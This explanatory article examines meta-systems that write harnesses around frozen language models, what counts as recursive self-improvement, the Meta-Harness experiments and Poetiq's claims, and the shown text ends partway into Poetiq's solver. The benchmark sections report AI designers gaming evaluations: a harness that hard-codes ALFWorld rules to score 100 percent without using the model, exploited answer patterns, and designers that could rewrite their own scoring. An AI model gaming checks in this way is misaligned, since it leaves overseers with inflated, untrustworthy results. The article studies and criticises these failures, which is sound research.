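# Meta-systems that design task-specific reasoning systems: do they improve themselves, and does it speed up AI progress?

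## What a meta-system is, and when its improvement counts as recursive

A meta-system is a program that writes and refines the software around a language model so that the model does better at a particular kind of task. It changes the prompts, the code and the order of steps the model follows, which engineers would otherwise write by hand, but leaves the model itself unchanged. Some meta-systems can also edit their own editing procedure. Poetiq, a startup, presents its meta-system as a faster and cheaper route to self-improvement than retraining models.

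The hope behind such claims long predates language models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to far surpass people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). It could therefore design still better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Good gave no algorithm, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. The argument also starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone, so it leaves open what happens when a much weaker program improves one part of itself.

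Only that weaker case exists today, and people describe it loosely. "Recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from a model that corrects its own work to a laboratory that doubles its pace every year. A single puzzle illustrates most of the definitions needed to distinguish these meanings.

### A puzzle, a harness and a designer

Suppose a puzzle shows four pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the left grid into the right one, and the task is to produce the missing right-hand grid of a fifth pair. The simplest approach is to paste the puzzle into a language model and take the grid it returns. Another is to use a short program that asks the model for code that carries out the rule, runs that code on the four complete pairs, and sends any error messages and wrong squares back with a request for another attempt. After at most ten attempts, the program applies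 the best code to the fifth pair.

Both arrangements use the same frozen model, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) do not change. The harness is the program around the model, including its prompts, code, memory and control flow. Ren and colleagues call it a "scaffold". A task agent is a model and its harness working together on a task. The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* likewise counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once without them.

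A harness can improve a model's results without changing the model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Moon, 2026) describes a harness that runs a frozen model through many rounds of work. Each round includes a check on the results and uses a fresh session, so only files, reports and the state of the code carry over. On the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, every model with room to improve scored higher in this harness than in its own provider's coding agent.

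When a program writes the harness, that program is the designer, which papers also call a meta-agent, a proposer or an improver. It is usually a language model with its own harness. The meta-system is the whole loop of designer, evaluation and stored results. For example, the designer might find from the records of a hundred puzzles that most failures on large grids came from running out of attempts, and propose a version of the harness that requests three programs at once and takes a vote. The meta-system then tries the old and new versions on the hundred puzzles, keeps the better one, stores the results and begins another round.

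Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for both the part that proposes changes and the machinery that evaluates, selects and applies them, so a change to their improver need not be a change to the designer. It can also be hard to tell whether an edit has changed the designer or the task agent, because the two often share a model and tools. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) offers a workable rule, which assigns a component to the task agent if the agent uses it while carrying out a task, and to the improvement procedure if its only job is to produce or judge lasting changes.

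The hundred puzzles that the meta-system uses to choose between versions are the search set. A fair score for the winner requires different puzzles, the test set, because a version can win partly through luck. Suppose fifty candidate harnesses would each solve 80 percent of such puzzles in the long run. Their scores on any given hundred puzzles would typically vary by about 4 points, and if their luck is independent, the best of the fifty would score about 88 percent despite being no better than the others.

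Besides benefiting from luck, a designer can build in tricks that work only on the search set. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) describes a meta-system that restrains this by limiting how many edits a candidate may bundle and using a critic to screen out proposals specific to one benchmark. Its gains still reached 14.1 points on the tasks used for the search, but at most 4.7 on five benchmarks not used in the search.

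### Four things that go by one name

The puzzle harness already does something people call self-improvement, because the model's third attempt is often better than its first. But the agent itself is unchanged when it starts the next puzzle. Liu and colleagues judge a loop by what it changes, regardless of where the criticism comes from, so a loop that runs code and returns real errors is still only refining an answer. They also cite work in which models that corrected themselves without outside evidence ended up with worse answers.

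A fixed designer changes something that lasts. Write H(t) for the harness after t rounds and D for the designer:

H(t+1) = D(H(t), results)

Later puzzles now run through a different program, and the gain may be large. But D has no index because the designer is the same in every round. This is ordinary optimisation, which has a long history. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program changed its play with experience, but Ren and colleagues class it as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one because its learning algorithm stayed the same.

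A self-editing designer obeys a different rule:

D(t+1) = D(t)(D(t), results)

Here D(t) appears twice, as the program doing the editing and as the text being edited. This is no more paradoxical than a text editor opening its own source code. In practice such a designer nearly always edits the harness too. An example is *Gödel Agent* (2024), whose name recalls a theoretical machine that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite worthwhile. It has a policy π for doing tasks and a learning algorithm I for making changes. One of its actions reads the current code of both, and another has a language model rewrite that code.

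Improvement accelerates, or compounds, when earlier improvements make later ones larger or reduce the resources needed for a gain of the same size. The term describes the size of the gains, not which program changes.

Achieving one of these does not guarantee the next. An agent can correct itself on a thousand puzzles and still begin the next one exactly as it began the first. A designer can keep improving a harness as long as there are improvements left to find, without any change to its own code. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that a steady supply of better agents does not establish that the ability to produce them has grown.

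Self-editing can fail to produce acceleration in two ways. The first is that the edits may not help. Earlier systems favoured descendants with high benchmark scores as parents of the next generation. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes a better coder will also be better at editing itself. The assumption is reasonable when one program is both task agent and designer, but the benchmark score measures only the program's coding, not its self-editing.

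Gains can shrink even when every self-edit helps. In an invented but plausible example, a starting harness solves 60 of 100 puzzles. The original designer raises the score to 70, and the next three versions of the designer raise it to 74, 76 and 77. The gains fall from 10 points to 4, 2 and 1 because each later designer inherits a harness whose easy failures have already been fixed. But if the fourth designer could take the original harness to 74 in one round, it would be better than the original designer, gaining 14 points instead of 10 from the same starting point. Scores capped at 100 percent eventually level off, so on such tests compounding may show only as a drop in the resources needed for the same gain.

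A designer that gets better at designing can produce gains that grow exponentially, grow more slowly, or shrink, so which pattern applies has to be measured. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, makes a popular but mistaken argument that ordinary self-improvement produces linear gains, while improving the ability to improve produces exponentially more at each step. That holds if each round multiplies the next gain by a constant above one. If each round instead adds a constant to the next gain, the total grows with the square of the number of rounds, which is fast but not exponential. If the first gain is 8 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total never exceeds 16.

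An accelerating curve also doesn't prove that a designer has edited itself. If a fixed designer D first changes the harness to record errors in more detail, its later rounds have better information to work with, and the gains may grow for a while even though D hasn't changed.

### Where the mechanism and the yardstick sit

Researchers disagree on how much of this the word "recursive" requires. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses it broadly, for any AI system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system for later work and further improvement. Lee applies the term to repeated edits of a harness around a frozen model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is stricter. It requires that a change the system keeps also alter how it produces the next improvement, and it places fixed loops at an earlier stage of the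 same progression. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey on robots and simulated bodies, also requires the change to affect the improvement process. Most of the systems it reviews improve themselves, but few make a recursive update by that standard.

Because the term is used so loosely, two papers can both report recursive self-improvement but describe quite different loops. To avoid this ambiguity, *Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) replaces the single label with two questions. Its framework extends generalized policy iteration, a classical reinforcement learning scheme in which a learner alternates between evaluating its current way of acting and improving it. In the classical scheme, both the rule for improving and the basis for evaluating lie outside the learner, but Yuan lets each of them vary.

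By one criterion, a process is recursive self-improvement if the improving mechanism is part of the agent, and ordinary policy improvement if it is not, however long it runs. This is the same distinction as the one between a self-editing designer and a fixed one, stated in terms of whether the designer is part of the agent.

Yuan also asks whether the standard for judging the agent lies outside it, and labels the possible answers anchored, goal drift and fully self-referential. In the coloured-grid puzzles, the standard is anchored as long as a puzzle-setter holds the correct answers, so a change that makes the agent worse will lower its score. If the designer may also rewrite the scoring code, the goal can drift. The score can then rise because the agent improved or because the marking became easier, and the reason can't be determined from the score alone. In the fully self-referential case,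 the model marks its own answers, and there is no outside standard to check them against.

The two questions are independent. *Gödel Agent* rewrites its own learning algorithm but receives its goal and utility function as inputs, so the improvement mechanism is part of the system and the standard for judging improvement is not. The July survey would not call this loop open-ended, because it reserves that term for systems that modify the criteria or machinery of improvement with no fixed external anchor. It describes improvement against a fixed outside evaluator as convergent and possible to evaluate, and open-ended improvement as divergent in principle.

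Tang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, gives a practical reason for giving up the anchor. On open-ended research, the outputs may exceed what human experts can reliably judge, which leaves the model itself as the best evaluator available. In Tang's method, one model proposes workflows for several cooperating copies of itself, runs and grades them, and then trains on the records, so the model is not frozen. After two such cycles, an open model with 27 billion parameters achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times the performance per output token on four public benchmarks. Those benchmarks are an outside check on the result, although the model graded its own work during the cycles. Tang expects the improved model to be a better optimiser and evaluator in turn, which would keep the process going, but two cycles are too few to show this.

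A self-improvement loop can test its changes without a benchmark. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent proposes several edits to itself, makes them in parallel, and merges what it learns from the surviving versions into one successor. The loop uses no scores on downstream tasks, but each version must pass a gate, and so must the merged successor. If the successor fails, the loop continues with the old agent. How far such a loop can drift depends on what the gates check.

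Yuan's questions concern how a system is built. To judge from evidence whether it has improved in the relevant sense, Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sets out three kinds of criteria: gains on tasks, retention of existing capabilities, and improvement in the procedure that produces the updates. Repeated optimisation can meet the first two indefinitely, so only a better update procedure marks the improvement as recursive. Wen finds that systems have improved their update procedures in limited settings, but without reliable acceleration.

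Checking for a better procedure means comparing the designers rather than their latest products. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes giving the old and new procedures the same starting learner and matched resources, then comparing the resulting learners. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the new procedure must both beat the old one and produce a gain itself, since doing slightly less damage than the old procedure does not count as beneficial improvement.

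Most published work does not go this far. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 90 studies that made strong use of the recursive label. In 81 of them, researchers evaluated the improved system in at least a broad sense, but they evaluated the improvement process less often. Only 17 studies included a null control, such as shuffled feedback or random acceptance of changes, to show how much of a gain comes from repetition and luck.

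### Three awkward cases

A puzzle solver that revises its answer seems easy to classify as answer refinement, because neither the harness nor the designer changes. The system in *Verify by Doing* (2026) is harder to classify because it edits its harnesses during a task. It revises the instructions, skills and working rubrics of both the part that acts and the part that evaluates, while the rules for editing and accepting changes stay fixed. It then resets everything before the next task. Within one long task, a fixed designer is revising a harness, but across a hundred tasks the system is only refining answers, because every task starts with the same harness. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim of "lasting" improvement has to specify how long the change lasted.

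Now suppose that a fixed designer has been gaining 5 points a round, and its owners replace the language model inside it with a stronger one. It begins to gain 9, so the curve bends upwards. The designer has improved, since the model is part of it, but it did not edit itself. The improvement came from whoever trained the new model. Often the owners upgrade the task agent at the same time, which makes the gains harder to attribute because the agent then starts from a higher score for reasons unrelated to design. The comparison from a common start controls for both upgrades by running the old and new designers on the same starting agent, with the same model inside both. In this example the new designer would have no advantage, because the code is identical.

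The verdict changes if the loop itself produced the stronger model. *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, has a configuration for each case. In the "Teacher" configuration, a fixed outside improver updates the model, the harness or both. In the "Self" configuration, the evolving pair of model and harness is also the improver, so each successor makes the next update. If the Self configuration produces a better model, the system has changed its own designer, but the test is still needed to show whether the new model designs better.

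The hardest case to classify as recursive or not is an AI laboratory whose staff use its current model to build the next one. Staff at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, use Claude this way. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Potarazu, 2026) cites company figures showing that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged there in May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that each engineer contributed about eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023.

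Improvement here could still be recursive even though no single program edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development, which can involve people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers together. Its defining feature is that improvements in one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. By that standard, the laboratory as a whole may well improve recursively even if none of its AI systems does so alone. A growing share of code written by AI would not settle whether it does, because that share measures how much the AI takes part rather than how much faster the next model arrives.

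A report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, offers more relevant evidence. METR estimated that a year of the company's recent benchmark progress would have taken about two years at the earlier pace, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio, who reports these figures, objects that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. The redaction makes the estimate hard for outsiders to check.

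### Whose self?

Whether the laboratory case counts as recursive depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. People who set the goals and judge the results make up most of the improving mechanism, and they are outside the system if it is Claude but inside it if it is Anthropic. Salvaggio makes this a general objection, asking what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Something has to generate the signal that guides each change, and Salvaggio doubts that a model can currently supply equally good signals for every layer of its own construction. Potarazu draws on Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy, to raise a similar worry that a machine can get better at a task without itself understanding what "better" means.

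Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, shows why the complaint matters. It could generate, modify and test its own problem-solving rules, so it could change the way it improved. But Ren and colleagues recall a criticism from 1987 that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Lenat therefore supplied much of the standard for judging EURISKO's changes.

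The objection applies more to the phrase than to the research. If a paper states which program proposes changes, which programs those changes reach, who or what scores them, and who approves the result, the word "self" matters little. *CARE* (2026), on customer-service agents in commercial use, is a good example. An in-house model improves from its own experience with customers, but an outside frontier model such as GPT does much of the work of reviewing episodes, finding causes and creating training material. Engineers repair faults that do not come from the model, and a person approves every new version before it goes into service. *CARE* describes the system as self-improving in its weights and training experience, but not autonomous.

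## How a fixed designer searches for a better harness

How well a fixed designer can improve a harness depends largely on how much of the harness it is allowed to rewrite and how much it can find out about earlier attempts.

### Agents written as code

Many early meta-systems searched over prompts alone. PromptBreeder, for example, varies the wording of an agent's instructions but keeps its sequence of steps, so it can't turn an agent that answers once into one that drafts five answers and takes a vote. Hu, Lu and Clune's *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) removed that restriction with an approach called ADAS, in which the designer writes the whole agent as a program. Since a language such as Python can express any computation, the search can in principle reach any combination of prompts, tools and steps.

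The Meta Agent Search algorithm supplies a framework of under 100 lines of code that handles chores such as querying a model and formatting a prompt. The designer writes only one function, which takes a task and returns an answer. An archive holds the agents found so far and usually starts with a few well-known designs, such as one that asks the model to reason before it answers. In each round, the designer reads the archive, describes a new idea in words, turns it into code, and twice reviews its own draft for novelty. The evaluator runs the result on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the designer gets up to five attempts to fix it. The agent then enters the archive with its score.

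The designer's instructions are to propose agents that are interestingly new as well as good, because a weak agent may contain an idea that a later one can use. Hu and colleagues saw this happen on small puzzles from ARC, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles like the one described earlier. The best agent refined its answers with an elaborate feedback mechanism that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. None of these ideas had produced a high score when it first appeared.

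In these experiments, GPT-4 designed the agents and the weaker GPT-3.5 ran them. After 25 rounds on ARC, the best discovered agent solved 13.7 percent of 60 test puzzles, against 8.0 percent for the best hand-designed one. That margin is somewhat inflated, because Hu and colleagues picked the agents for this comparison by their scores on the test puzzles. Separate searches on other subjects gave larger gains in mathematics, from 39.0 percent to 53.4, and in reading comprehension, from 65.8 to 79.4. In science, the gain over the best hand-designed agent was only 3 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did not know enough to answer the science questions, in which case no harness could have helped much.

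Several other systems follow the same cycle, which *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls "sample-evaluate-iterate" and tests. The ADAS version's weakness is that the designer learns little about an earlier agent beyond its code and score. The designer cannot tell from a score of 12 percent whether the agent misread the puzzle, wrote faulty code or ran out of attempts. Hu and colleagues recognised this and suggested, as future work, a designer that reads the detailed logs of each run.

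### The Meta-Harness loop

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, built such a designer. They state its goal as an optimisation problem:

H* = arg max over H of E[ r(τ, x) ]

Here x is a task of the kind in question, τ is the complete record, or trace, of a frozen model working on x inside the harness H, and r is the function that scores that trace. H* is the harness with the highest expected score for that model. The expectation covers every task of the kind, including ones nobody has collected, so the search can only estimate it by averaging over the search set.

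The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Evaluate a few existing harnesses on the search set, and save the code, scores and traces of each in its own folder.
2. Let the designer explore the folders and write one or more new harnesses.
3. Discard any new harness that fails a quick check of whether it loads and has the required functions.
4. Run the rest on the search set and save their code, scores and traces in new folders.
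5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then run the best harnesses on the test set.

If cost matters as well as accuracy, a harness is among the best when no other harness beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. These harnesses form the Pareto frontier.

The designer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.6 model. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Unlike many evolutionary methods, the algorithm has no rule for choosing which earlier harness to modify. The designer may edit the current best one, combine two earlier ones or start from scratch. Lee and colleagues report that it often built on a strong earlier harness without being told to.

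*MoMHa* (2026), which reimplements the method, describes what a folder contains. One file holds the harness's source code, another holds its score on every example, and a third has one line for each call to the model. A fourth records which model ran and which candidate the harness descended from. Short commands list the candidates, show the best ones, or show the differences between two.

Such folders are necessary because a single evaluation can generate up to 10 million tokens (pieces of words), far more than the designer can read at once. The designer therefore searches the files with ordinary text-search commands and opens what looks relevant. Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier methods that optimise text, such as GEPA, worked from at most about 30,000 tokens per step. In the most demanding search, the Meta-Harness designer opened a median of 82 files per round, of which about 41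 percent were source code and 40 percent were traces.

### Text classification, and a control for luck

In the text-classification experiment, a frozen open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, received labelled examples one at a time. The harness controlled what was stored and what the model saw when a new case arrived. The model had to predict the criminal charge that fits a case description in one dataset, the disease behind a set of symptoms in another, and the chemicals that react to form a given molecule in the third. The designer wrote 40 candidate harnesses over 20 rounds.

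The winning harness builds one long prompt that lists all the possible labels, shows the stored example of each label that most resembles the new case, and then adds pairs of examples that look alike but have different labels. It averaged 48.6 percent on the test sets and used 11.4 thousand tokens of extra context. The best hand-designed harness, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), averaged 40.9 percent and used 50.8 thousand tokens.

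The discovered harness's advantage over ACE varied by task. It led by 16 points on criminal charges and 9 on diseases, but on chemistry it scored 14 percent to ACE's 16. Most of the saving in context was available without any search, though the gain in accuracy was not. A plain harness that showed the model every labelled example reached 40.8 percent with only 12.3 thousand tokens.

Keeping the best of forty candidates can produce a gain by itself, and best-of-N sampling measures that gain. The designer writes each of N candidates from the same starting point, without seeing the others or their results, and the experimenters keep the best. If the loop does better with the same number of evaluations, the stored results probably helped.

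Lee and colleagues ran this control. They also ran the loop with some of the information missing from the folders. These are the resulting accuracies on the search set, in percent:

| What the designer could see | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other candidates (best-of-N) | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| Earlier code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Earlier code, scores and summaries of the runs | 34.9 | 38.7 |
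| Earlier code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

With code and scores alone, the designer did no better than independent sampling. Adding summaries written by a language model did not help, possibly because they left out details that would have explained failures. The designer beat independent sampling only when it had the full traces. The median column is more informative because picking the luckiest candidate cannot inflate it. But one lucky discovery early in a search can still raise the median by improving every candidate that builds on it, and Lee and colleagues report no spread across repeated searches.

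The control has since produced a similar result in a very different field. *Meta-RTL* (2026) describes a search for harnesses that optimise digital chip designs. Its designer also wrote 16 harnesses independently, each with a few trial runs but no access to the others. The best of the 16 had a utility score of 0.1813, while the harness from the loop reached 0.2630. On chip designs that were not used to develop either harness, the best independent harness fell to 0.1050 and the one from the loop scored 0.2660. The independent harness's drop would be expected if much of its lead over the other 15 came from luck.

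The importance of traces is less settled. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, used five frontier models as designers on four kinds of task. The models could request full traces but did so in only 7 of 180 runs, for a total of 21 requests. Designers that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less, but this is only a correlation, and a designer may read more because it is stuck. Lee and colleagues removed the traces and the gain disappeared, which is better evidence of cause, but they did so on only one task. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that a score for each case may often be enough to locate a failure.

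### Olympiad problems

In the mathematics experiment, the harness looks up solved problems in a collection of more than 500,000 and shows a few of them to the model as examples. The designer wrote 109 candidate harnesses over 40 rounds, using a search set of 250 olympiad problems and the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B.

The winning harness uses keywords to sort each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or a general category, and has a different retrieval method for each. For combinatorics it fetches 20 similar problems, removes near-duplicates, ranks the rest by similarity and difficulty, and shows the top three. For geometry it skips the ranking by difficulty and shows two close matches and one hard reference problem. The designer built this harness by merging two lines of earlier candidates, one better at geometry and the other at combinatorics.

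On 200 new problems of International Mathematical Olympiad difficulty, the average score of five models rose from 34.1 percent without retrieval to 38.8 percent with the discovered harness. All five improved, by 1.6 to 8.7 points, although the search had used only one of them.

Much of that 4.7-point gain comes from retrieval itself. BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, reached 37.5 percent on its own. The discovered harness is built on BM25, so the search added 1.3 points to an existing method. Another standard method, which compares numerical representations of the texts' meaning and retrieves the five closest problems, reached 38.1 percent. The discovered harness beat it by 0.7 points, or between one and two problems in 200. The harness has a clearer advantage in consistency, since the other method slightly lowered the scores of two of the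 five models.

### One decision in the search log

TerminalBench-2 consists of 89 long tasks, such as configuring a web server, that an agent must complete by typing commands into a computer. The designer started from two strong public harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. Lee and colleagues published extracts from its log, which show how the designer used what it read.

Terminus-KIRA scored 64.4 percent in this search. The designer concluded from the traces that fragments of an internal end-of-command marker were leaking into the text the model saw and causing the model to loop. Its first candidate harness removed the fragments, added a way to break out of a loop, and rewrote the prompt to make the agent clean up after itself. The score fell to 58.9 percent.

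The second candidate addressed a different fault. Some agents solved a task early and then spent 15 to 40 more steps checking it, because each check reset the record that the task was complete. The designer removed that mechanism but kept the marker fix and the new prompt. This candidate scored 57.8 percent.

Both failed candidates contained the new prompt, and the designer suspected that it was the cause. It reasoned that an agent told to clean up was deleting things it still needed. For the third candidate, it restored the old prompt and kept only the marker fix and the loop breaker. The score recovered to 63.3 percent, which suggested that the prompt had caused most of the harm and the marker fix little.

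Three more attempts to change the agent's existing behaviour also lowered the score. In round seven the designer left that behaviour in place and only added information at the start, which it expected to be safer. Before the agent begins, the harness now runs one command that lists the working directory, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. It puts the result in the opening prompt, which saves the agent the two to four turns it usually needs to find this out. The addition takes about 80 lines of code, and the harness with it was the best candidate in the search. It did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks.

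The scores alone are weak evidence for the designer's diagnosis of the prompt. If each candidate made one attempt at each task, luck would typically shift a score near 60 percent by about 5 points, nearly as much as the two drops. The designer also had the traces as evidence, but Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs that would confirm its explanation. The log is better evidence that the designer forms and tests hypotheses than that this hypothesis was right.

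A meta-system can also prevent such confusion with a rule. *AutoDesign* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for a harness that turns academic papers into posters. It divides the harness into five components and allows each update to change only one, which makes a gain or loss easier to trace to its cause. However, the rule also prevents the designer from trying changes to different components that work only in combination.

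### Searching and scoring on the same tasks

With Opus 4.6 as the frozen model, the discovered harness completed 76.4 percent of TerminalBench-2, compared with 74.7 percent for Terminus-KIRA. It ranked second among Opus 4.6 agents on the public leaderboard, behind ForgeCode at 81.8 percent, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that result from ForgeCode's public code. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, the discovered harness completed 37.6 percent and ranked first, 2.1 points ahead of the next agent.

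These results are weaker evidence than those from the other two experiments because the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. The designer read traces of its failures on those tasks, and the experimenters then kept the candidate that did best on them. The final score therefore includes any gain from luck or from features that suit only these tasks. The lead over Terminus-KIRA with Opus 4.6 is 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks.

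Lee and colleagues defend the choice by treating the benchmark as a "discovery problem", where the aim is to find a harness that does well on a hard and publicly contested set of tasks. Other teams also tune their harnesses on TerminalBench-2, so the leaderboard already compares systems built this way. The benchmark is small and expensive to run, and setting some tasks aside would have left the designer with less to learn from. Lee and colleagues also inspected the harnesses by hand and searched the code automatically for text copied from particular tasks.

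The point about expense is fair, because a search needs many runs. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) gives the number as K × N × r, where K is the number of candidates, N the number of tasks and r the number of repeats. Sixty candidates that attempt each of 89 tasks twice would need 10,680 runs, many of them long. The leaderboard argument is also sound, since rivals who tuned on the same tasks have the same advantage, but it supports only a claim about rank on this benchmark. Someone who wants to use the harness on other work needs to know how it performs on tasks the designer never saw. Searching the code for copied text cannot show this, because a harness can suit the 89 tasks by chance without naming any of them.

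*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes another meta-system that searched on all 89 tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later tested its method on tasks kept out of the search. They divided a corrected version of the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the winner and 34 for the final score. They switched off the part of the system that looks up existing harnesses, so that any gain had to come from the search loop. The average score across three models on the 34 test tasks was 63.2 percent both before and after the search.

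That result concerns a different designer from Meta-Harness, and other work with separate tasks is more encouraging. *HarnessBank* (2026) reports test gains of 9 to 15.4 percent on six sets of tasks, including TerminalBench-2. Much of the contrast may be because *HarnessBank* used the strong Claude Opus 4.8 to design harnesses for a much smaller model, whereas Wang and colleagues used the same model in both roles. The smaller model also often thought at length and then returned nothing, and much of the gain came from harnesses that recovered from this. A frontier model that already works well in a simple harness may not have a fault that is so easy to fix.

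Designers can also exploit a benchmark more directly. Lee and colleagues expected code to offer some protection, since coding models tend to write coherent algorithms and a reader could see any hard-coded answers. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-Harness and two other systems with the newer Opus 4.8 as designer. One benchmark, ALFWorld, simulates household chores such as finding a mug and putting it in a particular place. For the smallest task model, the designer expanded the harness from 66 lines to 503, and the new harness scored 100 percent on the search set. It never called the language model, and instead followed fixed rules and a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found.

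To measure how common this was, Ding and colleagues disabled the benchmark-specific tricks they could find in each harness and recorded how far its score fell. They also gave the original harness as much computing as the new one used, because a harness can score higher just by calling the model more often. Of the 25 combinations of system, benchmark and model, 21 showed a statistically significant gain on the search set. On average, tricks accounted for 54 percent of that gain and extra computing for 14 percent. In 5 of the 16 Meta-Harness cases, the new harness did worse than the original on tasks outside the search set.

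So the expectation that coding models would avoid hard-coded solutions did not hold on these tasks. But the tricks were visible in the code, as expected, and Ding and colleagues found them by reading it. Tricks explained nearly all of the gain on ALFWorld but little or none of the gain on software-engineering tasks.

*AutoDesign*, by Luo and colleagues, accepts an update only if it raises the score on the training tasks without lowering the score on a separate development set, whose results the designer never sees. This check should stop many changes that suit only the training tasks. But the development score is not a fair final score, because each accepted update had to pass on those same development tasks. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, where designers saw only an overall validation score, the final test score was below the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs. Such a check also cannot catch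 a trick that works on both sets. For example, if the same option is usually the correct answer in a benchmark, a harness that favours that option will pass. Ding and colleagues found harnesses that exploited this kind of pattern in a mathematics benchmark.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Meta-Harness repeatedly changes the harness but never the designer, so by the stricter definitions it is ordinary optimisation rather than recursive self-improvement. The designer does have more evidence in later rounds, and in round 10 of the TerminalBench-2 search it also drew on results from a separate, earlier search.

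People improved the designer's procedure before the search began. The designer works from a short written guide that explains its role, the layout of the folders and what it may not change. In Lee and colleagues' experience, the quality of this guide mattered more than the number of rounds or candidates. They advise running several short searches of three to five rounds just to correct the guide. People therefore still refine the designer's instructions by trial and error, even though the search improves the harness automatically.

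A loop is not recursive just because the same model does the tasks and designs the harness. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, GPT-5.4 does the tasks, analyses the failures and writes the changes. But the changes go into the harness of the agent that does the tasks, so the designer is no better equipped in the next round.

The easiest way to get a better designer is to wait for a better model. Lee and colleagues left most of the decisions to the coding agent partly so that Meta-Harness would improve as coding agents did. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive Claude releases and five successive GPT releases from November 2025 to July 2026 as designers, giving each the same starting harness and evaluation budget. Later releases generally achieved larger gains, though not at every step. This improvement came from the new models, which were developed outside the loop.

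Hu and colleagues had already pointed out in 2024 that the program that designs agents is also an agent, so a search like theirs could in principle improve it too. They called this "higher-order ADAS" and left it for future work.

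## Poetiq's meta-system: what was disclosed and what was measured

Hu and colleagues left the self-improving designer for future work, but Poetiq says it already creates agents through recursive self-improvement. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer, founded the company in 2025. It had raised $45.8 million by the end of January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Poetiq nabs $45.8M in seed funding for its LLM-enhancing ‘meta-system’* (2026). Poetiq's harnesses have scored highly on several hard benchmarks, and the organisers of one benchmark have verified the result. But Poetiq has not published the program it says improves itself.

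### The case against retraining

Pulse 2.0's *Poetiq* quotes the company describing language models as impressive databases of human knowledge but poor tools for deep reasoning. The company says this is why efforts to improve their problem-solving are "so slow and expensive". If a model already has the knowledge a task needs, a better procedure for using it could raise the score without changing the weights. Searching for such a procedure requires only ordinary calls to the model, while retraining requires access to the weights, suitable data and usually much more computing.

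The website Few Tokens adds that Poetiq's approach avoids a costly "fine-tuning trap". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on examples of one kind of task, and it has to be repeated when a better base model comes out. A harness can in principle run on the new model the same day. Poetiq's experience gives this some support. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the company had its system working with Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 within hours of their release.

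This is a reasonable argument for improving harnesses, but engineers or a fixed designer can improve them too. The claim that the improvement is recursive is separate, and public accounts place the recursion in different parts of the system. Poetiq says in its funding announcement that recursive self-improvement generates its agents, which suggests that the recursion is in the designer. The Indie Feed's *The Age of AI* (2026), a summary of a talk with Fischer, says the company builds "recursively self-improving AI reasoning harnesses", which suggests that it is in the harness. TechTalks uses "self-improving loop" for the way the harness revises its answer to a single puzzle, which is only answer refinement. Poetiq's wording does not settle whether the designer edits itself, because a fixed designer can also generate agents.

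### How the published solver works

Poetiq has published the harness it used on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two versions of the coloured-grid benchmark. The harness closely resembles the ten-attempt one described at the start, in which the model writes a program for the hidden rule and revises it after seeing its errors. Poetiq's version also gives programs partial credit for nearly correct grids.

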